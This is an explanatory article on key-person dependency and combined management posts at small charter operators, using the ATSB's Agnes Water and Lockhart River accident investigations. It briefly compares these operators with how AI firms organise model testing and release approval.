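# Key-person dependency and concentrated authority in small safety-critical operators

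## What small operators are and which posts check one another

An organisation has key-person dependency if it could not go on working safely after one particular person left or fell ill. It has concentrated authority if one person holds several posts or powers that exist to check one another. Both are common in small organisations whose mistakes can kill, mostly because these organisations have few people to share the work. Aviation has the longest record of the problem, in the charter firms, air taxis and tour companies that fly a handful of aircraft each. Young AI firms can be organised in a similar way, but there is much less evidence about the consequences.

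The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American operators, acknowledged in 2023 that smaller operators have fewer opportunities for checks and balances on safety decisions because they have fewer people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reports this acknowledgment in its review *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024).

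### What the certificate permits

An air operator certificate is a regulator's permission to carry passengers or cargo for payment. The FAA's *General Information* page for applicants describes the two versions the agency issues: an air carrier certificate for flights between states or abroad, or for carrying mail, and an operating certificate for flights within one state. Small companies mostly fly under Part 135 of the federal aviation rules. Part 135 on-demand operators may use aeroplanes with up to 30 passenger seats and a payload of up to 7,500 pounds, or any helicopter. On unlimited scheduled services, Part 135 operators may not use jets or any aeroplane with more than nine seats. Large airlines come under Part 121, which is stricter.

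The FAA certifies organisations, so a qualified pilot with an aeroplane is not enough. The FAA's *General Requirements for Certification* include a base, insurance, a drug and alcohol programme, and exclusive use of at least one suitable aircraft. A company of ordinary scope must also submit manuals and a training programme and name its managers.

### How many there are, and how small

According to the NTSB, about 1,850 companies held Part 135 certificates in 2024 and operated a total of about 11,760 aircraft. About 550 of the companies, or 30%, were single-pilot or single-pilot-in-command operators. A single-pilot operator may use only one named pilot, while a single-pilot-in-command operator has one captain and up to three co-pilots. The share of companies with only one pilot is therefore lower than 30%.

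Staff numbers give a better idea of how many people are available to do the work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the final rule that extended formal safety management to these operators, reports that in June 2023, 275 certificate holders had one employee and 812 had two to nine, so 59% of the industry had fewer than ten. Only 21 companies had 500 or more. The rule also lists 548 one-captain operators. If these include nearly all the one-employee companies, as seems likely, then about half of the one-captain operators have at least one other employee who could, in principle, check the captain's work.

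These counts of companies are a poor guide to how much flying each one does. One-captain operators can fly only limited hours in a year, and the FAA does not estimate hours by operator size. NetJets, at the other extreme, had 725 aircraft on the FAA list of 27 April 2026, according to Private Jet Card Comparisons' *FAA restores public list of Part 135 operators, aircraft after hiatus* (2026). A typical Part 135 passenger may well be flying with a large company, even though the typical company is tiny.

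### The posts

Aviation regulators and companies divide an operator's management into roughly the following posts. Titles and exact duties vary by country and company.

| Post | What the holder does | Whose work the holder checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable manager | Answers to the regulator for the whole operation, with power over its money and staff | All the other managers |
| Director of operations | Decides which flights the company takes; assigns crews and aircraft | Captains and schedulers |
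| Chief pilot | Manages the standard of the company's flying | The company's pilots |
| Check pilot | Tests whether other pilots meet the standard | Individual pilots and, indirectly, their training |
| Maintenance head | Keeps the aircraft airworthy and their records complete | Mechanics and repair contractors |
| Safety manager | Gathers hazard reports, analyses risks, tests whether the remedies work | Every department, operations above all |
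| Compliance monitor | Audits records and practice against the rules and the company's manual | Every department, the safety manager's included |

American law requires only some of these posts. *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter*, in the federal government's online regulations (the eCFR), lists three: director of operations, chief pilot and director of maintenance. An operator that uses only one pilot need not fill any of them, and the FAA may approve fewer posts for other operators. Each operator sets out its managers' duties and authority in its own manual, and must tell the FAA within ten days if a post gets a new holder or becomes vacant.

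The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* requires airlines to fill five full-time posts. Two of these, the director of safety and the chief inspector, exist largely to examine other people's work, and charter companies are not required to have them. The posts that charter companies must fill are those that run the flying and the maintenance.

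The 2024 rule partly fills that gap. It requires every Part 135 operator to have a safety management system, a set process for finding hazards, reducing risk and checking that the measures work. American rules call its head the accountable executive, a near equivalent of the accountable manager. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel* (2024) makes this person the final authority over operations "irrespective of other functions", so he or she may hold other posts. Under the 2019 text reproduced by LegalFix, the accountable executive designates managers to run the system, monitor whether risk controls work and report back. For operators where one pilot does everything, the FAA dropped the requirements that assume there are colleagues, such as designated safety managers and confidential employee reporting.

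Operators have until May 2027 to comply with the SMS mandate. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* describes a survey in which more than a quarter of responding helicopter and other vertical-flight operators were unprepared or only starting to prepare. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* reported in August 2026 that most operators had not yet said they would meet the requirement. A company can be well advanced without having declared anything, so this is only limited evidence that operators are unprepared. Still, at many small operators the safety manager's job is new or does not yet exist.

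### One flight, from booking to audit

Take an invented but ordinary charter: a twin-engine aeroplane, six passengers, out in the morning and back in the evening.

The director of operations accepts the booking and assigns a captain and an aircraft. Regulators call this the first tier of operational control, which means authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. The assignment depends on other people's work. A check pilot has tested the captain, the chief pilot has kept the captain's training up to date, and the maintenance head has made sure the aircraft is fit to fly. The director checks the captain's hours against the legal limit on duty time.

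The captain plans for the weather, fuel and loading, and in doing so checks the work others did before the flight. A captain can refuse an aircraft with an open defect, or a trip at the end of too long a day. Because this aeroplane has two engines, someone must also fill in a load manifest, which records the weights on board and the balance point. Operators of single-engine aircraft must stay within the same limits but don't have to write the figures down. The NTSB has been asking the FAA to change this since 1989, partly because inspectors can examine a written manifest afterwards.

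The second tier of control is the decision to let a flight go. At most Part 135 operators, the captain makes this decision, either alone or jointly with a colleague on the ground. A scheduled airline has a dispatcher, a certificated flight planner who shares responsibility with the captain and can cancel the flight. In 2024 the NTSB recommended dispatchers for all Part 135 operators except those with only one captain, because it accepted that hiring another person might not be practical for them.

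Requiring two people to agree on a decision is a check only if they discuss it. An air tour company in Ketchikan, Alaska, required its flight schedulers to assess the weather and agree with the pilot that each flight could go safely. On 25 June 2015, the scheduler on duty and the pilot did not discuss the weather. The pilot, who had flown tours in the area for less than two months, made the decision alone, and he and his eight passengers died when the aeroplane hit a mountainside. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately trained or supervised the scheduler.

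After the charter flight lands, the captain writes up a sticking fuel gauge, and the maintenance head has it repaired. The captain also reports that the evening forecast arrived late. The safety manager looks for the same complaint from other crews and, if there is a pattern, works out a remedy. Some companies record flight data, which lets the chief pilot see how the approach was flown. Months later, the compliance monitor compares the papers for this and other flights (duty record, manifest, training file, maintenance release) with the manual. The findings go to the accountable manager, who can spend money or replace people. An FAA inspector may also review the same papers as an outside check.

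Giving one person two of these posts can remove a check. If the director of operations also captains the flight, nobody else considers whether that captain is too tired to take it. If the director is also the accountable manager, an audit finding about crew assignments goes to the person who made those assignments.

### Three conditions that look alike

In the smallest companies, one person often holds all the posts, owns the business and does the flying. People loosely call this "a one-man band", without distinguishing the three conditions.

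The first is that one person holds several posts. In November 2011 an air ambulance aeroplane ran out of fuel and crashed near Riverwoods, Illinois, killing three people. The company had four aeroplanes, three pilots and a mechanic. Its president was also its director of operations, and he was responsible for monitoring every flight and approving every departure. The NTSB found that he neither reviewed the company's fuel log nor assigned anyone else to review it. An employee with no stake in the business can also hold several posts. Suppose absentee owners hire one manager as both director of operations and chief pilot, and two senior captains are qualified to take over. The owners could dismiss the manager and the company would carry on, but while one person holds both posts, nobody at that level checks the manager's decisions.

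The checks in the table don't limit control through shares or votes. The FAA requires US citizens to hold at least 75% of an operator's voting interest, but this is a test of nationality, and one citizen can hold all of it. An investor could hold 80% of the votes and have no job in the company, while four different people run operations, flying, maintenance and safety, each with a trained deputy. The company would have every check in the table, but the investor could still choose the board and, through it, remove any manager who keeps saying no. Under the eCFR text, anyone in a position to exercise control over the operation, not just the named managers, must have suitable training, experience and expertise, but this doesn't limit how much control one person has.

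Lastly, a company may be unable to work without one person. The single-pilot operator is the clearest example, because the FAA lists the pilot by name and certificate number and says that nobody else is authorised to fly for the company. If that pilot has flu, the company cannot operate. This dependency can exist even where no one has concentrated authority in any sense. For example, four partners might own a single-captain operator in equal shares, with one running operations, another running maintenance, and the captain employed without shares or a management post. The flights would still stop if the captain broke a leg.

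The distinction matters because fixing one condition can leave the others in place. Training a deputy ends the dependency on a key person, but a deputy who takes over will hold the same posts and so review his or her own work. Splitting the posts does little to limit an owner who can dismiss everyone who holds them.

### The nearest equivalents in an AI firm

AI developers have people who do comparable jobs, under titles that differ from firm to firm.

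| Question | Air operator | AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Nobody; a manufacturer does | Research and engineering teams |
| Who tests it? | Check pilot (for crews), maintenance head (for aircraft) | Evaluation team, including staff who attack the model to find its faults |
| Who approves release? | Director of operations and captain | A senior executive or a release committee |
| Who looks for hazards? | Safety manager | Head of safety |
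| Who audits? | Compliance monitor | Internal audit, or an outside assessor |
| Who answers for the whole? | Accountable manager | Chief executive |

The match is weakest in the first row. A charter company buys an aeroplane that another company designed and built under separate certificates, so a lot of checking has happened before the operator exists. An AI developer designs and tests the model and usually runs the service too. In that respect it resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than an air taxi firm. According to the FAA, an international review after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes recommended that the agency encourage manufacturers to have a safety function independent of their design organisation. That advice probably applies to an AI firm more directly than anything in Part 135.

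Testing also differs, because a check pilot measures a person against a standard based on public regulations, while an AI evaluation team typically measures a model against the firm's own frontier safety framework. This framework is the firm's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, and the firm can revise the standard it sets even though it wants the model to pass.

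AI firms also have no post equivalent to a captain's. A captain can refuse to go and, being on board, has a strong reason to get the decision right. An engineer at an AI firm may object to a release but does not normally have the power to stop it, and whoever does have that power shares the risk only as other members of the public do.

An audit can also repair less after a model's release than it can in aviation. A flight is over in hours, and the auditor's findings can improve the next one. A released model keeps serving many people at once, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it run), nobody can recall the copies. More therefore depends on the people who test and approve the model before release.

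## How reviewing one's own work removes a check

A self-review is a check by the person who did or approved the work. On paper it can look like any other check, but it finds fewer errors than a check by somebody else, because the reviewer still holds the mistaken belief that led to an error.

If a mechanic knows that an engine needs new oil every 50 flying hours, but not that it also needs new oil every four months however little it flies, he will write "50 hours" on the aircraft's papers and leave out the four-month limit. If he wrote "500" by mistake, he would probably notice when he reread the papers, because he knows the right figure. He won't notice the missing limit, because he is checking the papers against what he already believes. He will find that they agree, and may well end up more confident than before.

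### A formula for what gets through

Suppose someone makes *e* errors in a piece of work. A share *c* of them come from beliefs that the reviewer also holds, so the reviewer is bound to miss those. The rest get an ordinary check, in which the reviewer misses a share *m* through haste, tiredness or bad luck. Then:

errors remaining = e × [c + (1 − c) × m]

In an example with invented figures, a piece of work contains 20 errors and the normal miss rate is 0.1. A reviewer who shares none of the author's mistaken beliefs (c = 0) misses 2 errors on average. A reviewer who shares the beliefs behind 80% of the errors (c = 0.8), as the author might, cannot catch those 16 and misses an average of 0.4 of the other four, leaving 16.4 errors.

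| Share missed through the same belief (c) | Errors left of 20, if m = 0.1 | Errors left of 20, if m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |

The last column (also invented) shows what happens if the reviewer takes twice as much care. An independent reviewer then leaves one error instead of two, but a self-reviewer with c = 0.8 hardly improves. Extra time and repeated readings mostly reduce *m*, while reducing *c* requires new information, usually from someone with different beliefs.

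Self-review can have an advantage because authors know their own work, so their *m* may be lower than a stranger's. If *c* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.02, a self-reviewer leaves about 1.4 errors out of 20, compared with the stranger's 2. Self-review may be adequate for catching accidental writing mistakes. A colleague's *c* is not always zero either, especially if the colleague learned the job from the author.

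The formula sets out the reasoning and is not a research finding. It assumes that the reviewer wants to find the errors. Some of the failings in the accident below fit that assumption, but others probably don't.

### The accident at Agnes Water

Wyndham Aviation was a charter company at Agnes Water, on the coast of Queensland. It flew visitors to camp sites beside two nearby beaches, landing on the sand. On 10 January 2017 it had 12 passengers to take to Middle Island, about 22 km away, in two four-seat Cessna 172s. The chief pilot and the company's only other pilot each flew one.

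The other pilot left first, at about 10:30, with three passengers. Tides could leave ruts and soft patches in the sand, so the company's practice was to fly along the beach to inspect it before the first landing of the day. He was doing this at about 60 feet and 230 km/h when the engine lost all power. He thought only water lay ahead, so he climbed a little and then turned left towards the beach. The aeroplane hit the sand about 25 seconds after the engine failed. One passenger died, and the pilot and the other two passengers were seriously injured.

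This account comes from *Collision with terrain following an engine power loss involving Cessna 172M, VH-WTQ* (2019), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The bureau never found out why the engine stopped. It judged that landing straight ahead would have been safest, since at least 820 metres of beach remained, but the pilot could not see all of it from the cockpit and had only seconds to decide.

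The chief pilot owned the company and both aeroplanes, and was its managing director and chief executive. He was also head of airworthiness and maintenance control, responsible for tracking the aircraft's hours and scheduling their maintenance. He flew most of the flights, ran the commercial side and helped to manage business at the camp sites. Under Australian rules, a chief pilot had to monitor flying standards and make sure crews followed the loading procedures. At Wyndham he was mostly monitoring himself and one casual employee whom he had introduced to beach flying.

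Outside checks on the flying were limited. Each pilot had a flight review with an instructor every two years, but it covered general skills and didn't include a beach inspection. The rules did not require a company of this kind to test its pilots regularly in its own procedures.

### Four practices that nobody else reviewed

The chief pilot said he normally inspected the beach from 50 feet, at cruising speed and without flap. The other pilot said he flew at 150 to 200 feet, but satellite data from 19 of his earlier inspections showed a median height of 56 feet. Common training guidance was to make a first pass at 500 feet and go lower in stages, with some flap out to slow the aeroplane. Another charter company that used a beach had a minimum of 300 feet.

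Towards the end of Wyndham's usual run, an engine failure would have forced the pilot to ditch. The chief pilot told the ATSB that he had not considered an engine failure during a low inspection. He regarded the flights as very safe because there was almost always a beach underneath. His own inspections took Cessna 172s, which have fixed wheels, over water at 50 feet, even though he had written a rule into the operations manual that only aeroplanes with retractable wheels could fly over water. He had written the rule because he thought that ditching a Cessna 172 was dangerous.

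This looks very much like *c*. If he believed that a beach was always within reach, neither writing the manual nor flying the route again would have prompted him to ask about the engine. The other pilot shared the belief, and both men said that they recognised the exception only after the accident. By contrast, the man who briefly stood in as chief pilot in late 2015 said that he made his first pass no lower than 500 feet and went down only if he needed a closer look.

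Company procedure required actual weights for passengers and baggage, but the pilots estimated them and used ready-made load sheets. One version of the sheet assumed 65 kg per passenger, when the average Australian man weighed 86 kg and the average woman 71 kg. The pilot's sheet for the accident flight, which investigators received only in November 2018, put the aeroplane about 15 kg below its maximum take-off weight, but the ATSB calculated that it was at least 17 kg above.

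The chief pilot was there while the aeroplane was being loaded, and his estimates were similar to the other pilot's. He was in effect a second reviewer, but he used the same method, and a set of scales would have been a better check. His own aeroplane was probably about 21 kg too heavy that morning, even before counting baggage.

The manual also required pilots to secure cargo with ropes, straps or nets. Investigators found no restraints in the wreckage, and both pilots confirmed that they didn't use nets or anything similar in any of the company's aircraft. This is harder to blame on a mistaken belief, because anyone who read the manual and looked in the baggage compartment could see that the baggage wasn't secured as required.

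Small aircraft need an inspection after every 100 hours of flight, so someone has to count the hours. Until the end of May 2015, the company copied the aeroplane's hour meter reading onto the maintenance release, the document that tracks flying time and the maintenance due. Mechanics at an outside firm then used the readings to work out the aircraft's total time in service.

In March 2015 inspectors from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), the Australian regulator, pointed out that the column should contain the total time in service, not the meter reading. From 1 June the company entered a running total and stopped recording the meter reading, which was the only figure in the daily record that didn't depend on anyone's estimate. The shortfall began at that point.

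Between 1 May 2015 and the accident, the documents showed 207.3 hours of flight, while the meter showed about 303.8. The company had left out about 96 hours, or 32% of the actual flying. Recent entries mostly allowed 15 minutes for a return trip that took 17.5 on average, and omitted short hops between the beaches. Flights on some days were missing. As a result, the aeroplane had two periodic inspections when it should have had three, and missed at least one oil change.

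The chief pilot normally made these entries, and said he did not know they were too low. He was also the head of maintenance control, so he was the person who should have noticed. If anyone else had compared the total with the meter once a month, the gap would have been obvious almost immediately.

An outside firm can also miss errors or make its own. A worksheet from the November 2015 inspection contains a meter reading that implies 155.9 hours since the previous inspection, but the maintenance release showed 93.7, and the lower figure stayed in the record. The oil-change example at the start of this section is also real. The maintenance firm told the ATSB that it had not understood that the four-month limit applied as well as the 50-hour one, and it had been issuing papers without the four-month limit since at least May 2014.

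### What the regulator saw

CASA had dealt with the chief pilot before Wyndham Aviation flew from Agnes Water. In late 2007 another pilot complained about flights he had made for an earlier business, and supplied a video of manoeuvres, described in CASA's files as "aerobatic and erratic", with three passengers on board. CASA suspended his licences until he passed an examination and a flight test in 2008. In July 2009 he pleaded guilty to four offences, including operating commercially without an air operator certificate and failing to record an aircraft's total time in service on a maintenance release. Prosecutors withdrew two other charges, for reckless operation and illegal aerobatics.

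He and a business partner had meanwhile bought Wyndham Aviation, and they proposed him as its chief pilot. CASA refused to approve him while the enforcement case was open, so the company began flying in June 2009 with a chief pilot who did not own it. The directors then reported difficulties with this pilot's behaviour, unrelated to the flying, and he resigned in June 2010.

CASA assessed the owner for the post in July 2010 and failed him, because his answers on the manual and the regulations were "well below the level expected of a chief pilot". He studied, tried again in September and passed. An inspector had argued in the files on his application that, as one of the company's directors, "he would seek to be particularly compliant". This argument has some merit, since an owner has more to lose than an employee if the regulator closes the company. But an owner also gains directly from each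 extra passenger and each thrilling flight, and after September 2010 no other manager was in a position to object.

In October 2009 an industry association objected to the company's advertisements for aerobatic flights. CASA officers visited the company and accepted the staff's assurances that they flew within the rules. The staff also told CASA that passengers' equipment travelled to Middle Island by amphibious vehicle, so overloading was not an issue. In June 2012 a resident of Agnes Water reported that the chief pilot routinely performed aerobatics with frightened passengers. CASA did not have time to investigate fully before the company's certificate was due to expire that month, so it renewed the certificate for the standard three years and looked at the resident's video afterwards. The video did not show the aircraft's registration or any clear breach. The resident wrote again in 2013,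 and an inspector who then looked at social media found "unprofessional behaviour" but no proof of an offence.

CASA also carried out two scheduled one-day inspections at the company. In February 2011 one inspector interviewed the chief pilot and went through the records. Among other things, he found several days on which nobody had entered the hours flown, and he noted that record-keeping needed to improve. He also noted that the chief pilot was already working as head of maintenance control, although CASA had never assessed him for the role. As far as CASA could later tell, it never assessed him.

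Three inspectors visited in March 2015 and made nine findings. They reported that the chief pilot had a significant workload as owner and manager, and limited time for his duties as chief pilot and head of maintenance control. They also reported that he knew little about what the manual required of him as head of maintenance control, and saw a risk that the company would drift into regularly breaking the rules. When they criticised the standard load sheets, the company replied in writing that it would "now weigh all passengers and luggage", but the ATSB found that it did not do so. CASA renewed the certificate for another three years in June 2015.

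Nearly two years before the accident, the inspectors had found that one man was overloaded in two safety posts. Their findings dealt mainly with the records, and he kept both posts. At the end of 2015, CASA staff noted that another site visit was needed in 2016, but none took place before the accident.

Neither inspection examined the company's beach flying, although this was its main business. Yet in June 2016 an inspector recorded the beach landing areas as a hazard whose risk "has been managed". He later explained that he had no information suggesting the procedures had changed since CASA accepted them. Those procedures gave no height for the pilots' inspection passes, and CASA staff said they may have assumed the pilots followed normal guidance.

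CASA staff said that so little surveillance was normal for a company of this size, and that the yearly checks recommended in their own manual were unrealistic with their resources. The chief pilot said that he had repeatedly invited inspectors to come on a flight. CASA staff replied that the pilots would probably have flown differently with an inspector watching.

### Did the missing review cause the accident?

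The ATSB classed the absence of regular, independent review as a factor that increased risk rather than one that contributed to the accident. It put the missing hours, the estimated weights and the unsecured baggage in the same category. It listed the low passes and the weak preparation for an engine failure as contributing factors. The investigators had no evidence that the skipped maintenance stopped the engine, and they thought that a slightly lighter aeroplane would very likely have crashed with similar consequences.

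There is still a plausible link, because an independent reviewer might have questioned the low passes. The ATSB wrote that the lack of review "enabled flight operations to deviate from relevant standards", but it did not say that a reviewer would have prevented the crash.

The closest evidence on whether a reviewer would have noticed the danger comes from the stand-in chief pilot, and it suggests that one might not have. He was an experienced instructor who already carried out the pilots' flight reviews, and he made his own beach inspections from a safer height. But he watched little of the other pilot's routine flying and saw nothing there that worried him. With no written procedure to compare against, he may not have realised how low his colleague normally flew. A reviewer who relied on the training guidance that the ATSB examined could also have missed the danger, because the guidance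 didn't specifically discuss engine failure during a low inspection. A reviewer who downloaded the aeroplane's satellite tracks would have had a much better chance than one who asked the pilots, because the tracks showed 56 feet and the pilots said 150 to 200.

The reasons for the company's many problems are also unclear. The ATSB thought the chief pilot probably had a heavy workload, but found it difficult to determine whether the workload was excessive or had led to any of the problems. It pointed out that recording flying hours correctly is not complicated, and mentioned the commercial incentive to entertain people on their way to an adventure camp.

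In its response to the draft report, CASA instead blamed "a culture of wilful, or at least habitual, non-compliance", and doubted that more oversight would have changed the operator's attitude. CASA had an interest in this view because it was answering criticism of its own surveillance. Still, the view fits some of the evidence well, particularly the unsecured baggage and the broken promise to weigh passengers. It fits the low passes less well, if the chief pilot was truthful in saying that he had never considered the possibility of an engine failure during one.

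If the manager holds a mistaken belief, someone who sees the work afresh can correct it by pointing it out. If the manager already knows about the fault and tolerates it, the reviewer also needs a way to get it fixed. At Wyndham, any internal finding would have gone to the chief pilot. The ATSB accepted that a company this small could not run a full safety management system, but it still considered regular, independent review important. Australia has since made rules that generally stop a chief executive from also serving as safety manager.

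Wyndham never tried any of this. CASA suspended its certificate on 27 January 2017, and the company asked for its cancellation in March. The ATSB's separate entry on the missing review (ATSB, 2019) lists the issue as "No longer relevant" because the operator had stopped flying.

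## How combined posts overload one manager

At Agnes Water, investigators could not say whether the chief pilot's workload had led to any of his company's failings. It is a plausible cause, because a manager with several posts can run out of time and stop carrying out some checks altogether. When a manager reviews his own work, by contrast, the check is still done, even if it finds little.

Every management post includes work that cannot wait. Passengers arrive for a flight at a set time, wages are due on a set day, and a pilot whose test has expired may not fly until someone tests him again. Supervision, which means watching how people normally work and correcting it, seldom has a deadline. If a chief pilot skips a visit to a distant base this month, no customer complains and nothing shows up as overdue, so an overloaded manager will tend to drop supervision first. He then lacks the information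 that would have shown him it was needed, and may honestly believe that all is well.

### An hours budget

Suppose one man runs a small operator, serves as its chief pilot, tests its other pilots and flies ordinary passenger trips, which pilots call line flying. He has about 45 working hours a week. The figures here are invented.

| Work | Hours needed | With a deadline this week | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
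| Running the company | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Chief pilot | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Checking pilots | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Line flying | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 45 | 32 |

The work with deadlines takes all 45 hours, and the other 32 hours of work don't get done. The ten hours lost from running the company include planning and recruitment, so he never hires anyone who could share the work. The 14 hours lost from the chief pilot's post are mostly supervision: riding along on flights, reading pilots' reports and keeping the manual up to date. He still carries out the tests that fall due, but he cuts the teaching and discussion around them. The files hold a signed form for every test, so an inspector who reads them may not notice that anything is missing.

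A real manager wouldn't order his tasks this strictly and would find an occasional hour for supervision. But even if he worked 60 hours a week, 17 hours of work would be left undone, and he would be flying tired. Handing over the line flying would still leave him with 12 hours more work than fits in a 45-hour week, or 20 hours more if he handed over the checking instead. He has to give up both to get down to 45. Growth makes the overload worse, because twice as many pilots need roughly twice as much checking and supervision.

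### Transair's chief pilot

On 7 May 2005, an aeroplane belonging to Transair, a Brisbane company, flew into a ridge near Lockhart River in north Queensland, killing all 15 people on board. Most of what follows comes from the ATSB's final report on the accident, *Collision with Terrain 11 km NW Lockhart River Aerodrome* (2007).

Transair started in 1989 as a charter company. It began scheduled passenger flights in 2001 and added routes in New South Wales in 2004. By the time of the accident it had 25 pilots and five bases, but its management structure had not changed since February 2000.

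Australian law named four key posts in an operator: chief executive, head of flying operations, head of training and checking, and head of maintenance control. One man, the chief pilot since 1989, held the first three. The maintenance controller held the fourth. He was also the safety manager, and told investigators he felt "a bit stretched". An operations manager helped the chief pilot with administration but did not fly for the company.

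The chief pilot also did most of the training and testing. He trained about 12 pilots a year to fly particular types of aircraft, which the ATSB estimated would take about 12 weeks if done properly. Base checks test emergency procedures and instrument flying, without passengers on board. The company's 15 or so pilots of the Metro, its main passenger aeroplane, should have had up to 30 of these checks a year between them. The chief pilot carried out nearly all the base checks that took place, and about half of the line checks, which examiners make on normal flights.

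The manager also did some training and checking for other Australian operators, and was a shareholder and director of an affiliated company in Papua New Guinea. Pilots who had worked there said he was involved in its daily management and visited 12 times a year for two to seven days each time, which would total 24 to 84 days a year. He said he made at most six visits and did not run the company from day to day.

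Transair's manual required the chief pilot to analyse the workload and decide how many check pilots the company needed, much like the budget above. Investigators found no record that he had ever done so.

The manual gave him a deputy chief pilot to manage the training and checking programme, but the deputy said he did not know about most of these duties. The deputy flew mainly at night and was rarely in the office during business hours. A second check pilot worked on contract and described his involvement as minimal.

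### What he left undone

Classroom training for a new aircraft type was supposed to last four days. Several pilots said the chief pilot gave them no classroom teaching, only a training manual to read and an examination paper to hand back. The contract check pilot spent five days on the same course. The chief pilot said he adjusted the course to each person's experience. In 2001 he gave three days of individual teaching to a senior inspector from the regulator, CASA, but that inspector had flown heavy jets for an airline, whereas some of the pilots who received only the manual had never flown a turbine aircraft.

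Pilots had one base check a year, although the rules required two. Lack of time may explain this, but so may the chief pilot's belief that one base check and one line check were enough. One CASA inspector thought he might be right. Supervisory pilots, who weren't approved to test anyone, carried out the line checks that the chief pilot didn't do.

Supervision was weakest at Cairns, about 1,400 km from Brisbane, where five pilots flew scheduled services to Bamaga and, from August 2004, to Lockhart River. The chief pilot had made one of them base manager, mainly because of his length of service, and did not assess his performance. The chief pilot said he relied on feedback from CASA's audits. CASA inspectors had flown on services from Cairns during two audits, but never with the base manager.

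The chief pilot said that he went to Cairns about every three months and had extensive meetings with the pilots. The pilots said that he didn't use these visits to raise flying standards. In April 2004 the base manager asked for a pay rise, pointing out that the Cairns operation "takes very little involvement on your behalf". That August he complained to the chief pilot that he had learned about their scheduled services to Lockhart River from a local newspaper article published eight days before the first flight.

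A supervisor could have found many problems. The only instrument approach to Bamaga (a set path for descending through cloud) used satellite navigation, and two of the five Cairns pilots were not qualified for this type of approach. Transair did not provide the training, so pilots had to arrange it themselves. In April 2005 one of the two, a 21-year-old copilot, described a flight to Bamaga in an email to family and friends. His captain that day was not qualified either. They could not see the ground from the lowest safe altitude, went down through a gap in the cloud to 500 feet among rain showers, and needed several attempts to find the aerodrome.

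### The flight

About a month later the same copilot flew with the base manager from Bamaga towards Cairns, with 13 passengers and a stop at Lockhart River. The cloud there was probably between 500 and 1,000 feet above sea level. The manager, who was the captain and very likely at the controls, chose the satellite approach. He knew that the copilot wasn't qualified for it and that company policy required both pilots to be. Both men were qualified for another approach at Lockhart River, which used a ground radio beacon.

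On the satellite approach, pilots descend in stages between fixed points, with a minimum safe altitude for each stage. The aeroplane's display gave the distance to the next point, not to the end of the approach, so the crew had to keep working out where they were. The captain could not easily read the display from his seat and probably relied on the copilot to tell him what it showed.

He was also flying too fast. The aeroplane passed the first point of the approach at 229 knots, when the manual's range was 120 to 180, and a later one at 177 knots, when the range was 85 to 130. It descended below the minimum safe altitude and hit trees about 90 feet below the top of a ridge, 11 km from the aerodrome. Nothing was wrong with its engines or controls. The cockpit voice recorder had failed and nobody saw the crash, but the ATSB concluded that the pilots were probably very busy and had lost track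 of their position.

A more modern terrain warning system would probably have prevented the accident by giving about half a minute's warning. Transair had told CASA in 1999 that it would fit such systems, but this aeroplane did not have one. The rules did not require one until the end of June 2005.

### From his workload to the crash

The captain had flown this type of approach with unqualified copilots before, and had a history of flying too fast. These habits are the main link between the chief pilot's workload and the accident. The ATSB thought more frequent, active and independent monitoring would have been more likely to reveal them, but was less sure that extra base checks would have. A formal test shows whether a pilot can fly correctly, but he may fly differently on an ordinary day.

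Gaps in training are a second link. The copilot had no formal training in satellite approaches, and neither pilot appears to have taken Transair's courses on working as a crew or avoiding high ground. The short classroom course matters less, because investigators found no sign that poor knowledge of the aeroplane's systems contributed.

The ATSB drew three effects from the way Transair had concentrated its management:

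- The chief pilot could hardly do all his duties often enough, for long enough or to a proper standard.
- Nobody independent regularly evaluated the training and checking, since he trained most of the pilots and then tested them himself.
- Pilots had fewer ways, and less reason, to report concerns about management decisions, because the only other person to tell was the safety manager, who worked for him.

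The contract check pilot reviewed one of the New South Wales bases in 2004. He reported that the operation was below the standard for scheduled services and that captains did not consistently follow procedures. He said he never received a reply, and the chief pilot could not recall receiving the report.

The ATSB classified Transair's structure, with all three effects, as a contributing factor, unlike the missing review at Agnes Water. The bureau defines this as a factor without which the accident, or another contributing factor, would probably (with a likelihood above 66%) not have occurred. The finding is therefore less definite than it sounds, because the structure could qualify by causing weak supervision, which in turn made the accident more likely. If there were two such links, independent of each other and each only just above 66%, the chance that a better structure would have prevented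 the accident by that route would be about 44%. The real links may have been stronger, and there was more than one route.

The evidence from Transair also doesn't separate the effects of overload from those of the chief pilot's attitude. The ATSB listed as another contributing factor that he "did not demonstrate a high level of commitment to safety". Lack of time could explain the short courses and thin supervision at Cairns, but not why Transair used an aeroplane on scheduled services after CASA had specifically told him not to, or started scheduled flights before it had permission. He had also stopped crew cooperation training because, he said, his two instructors contradicted each other. And he chose part of his workload, including the work in Papua New Guinea. More free time would probably have improved the supervision, but only if he had chosen to use it for that.

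### The regulator's part

CASA had noticed the overload more than five years before the accident. After an audit in December 1999 found serious weaknesses in Transair's management, a CASA manager noted that the chief pilot was "attempting to personally do too much". The auditors recommended asking him to show why CASA should not cancel his approval. In response, he appointed base managers and a maintenance controller, and promised to appoint a deputy and a safety officer. CASA planned to get weekly progress reports and carry out a special audit after 90 days, but its files contained no evidence that it did either.

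Transair then expanded in small steps, and CASA approved them one at a time. On the approval forms, inspectors wrote "nil change", "satisfactory" or "not required" beside the item on the company's structure. They did not reassess the chief pilot when he moved from charter to scheduled flying. CASA explained that the company had changed very gradually, but gradual changes can add up to an impossible workload even when each one looks reasonable.

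CASA's manual described it as preferable for different people to be chief pilot and head of training where the company was large enough. It didn't define "large enough" or explain how to judge whether one person had too much to do. Several inspectors in the Brisbane office knew of no other scheduled operator where one person held the same three posts. Another inspector recalled one, which had closed after a fatal accident in 2001.

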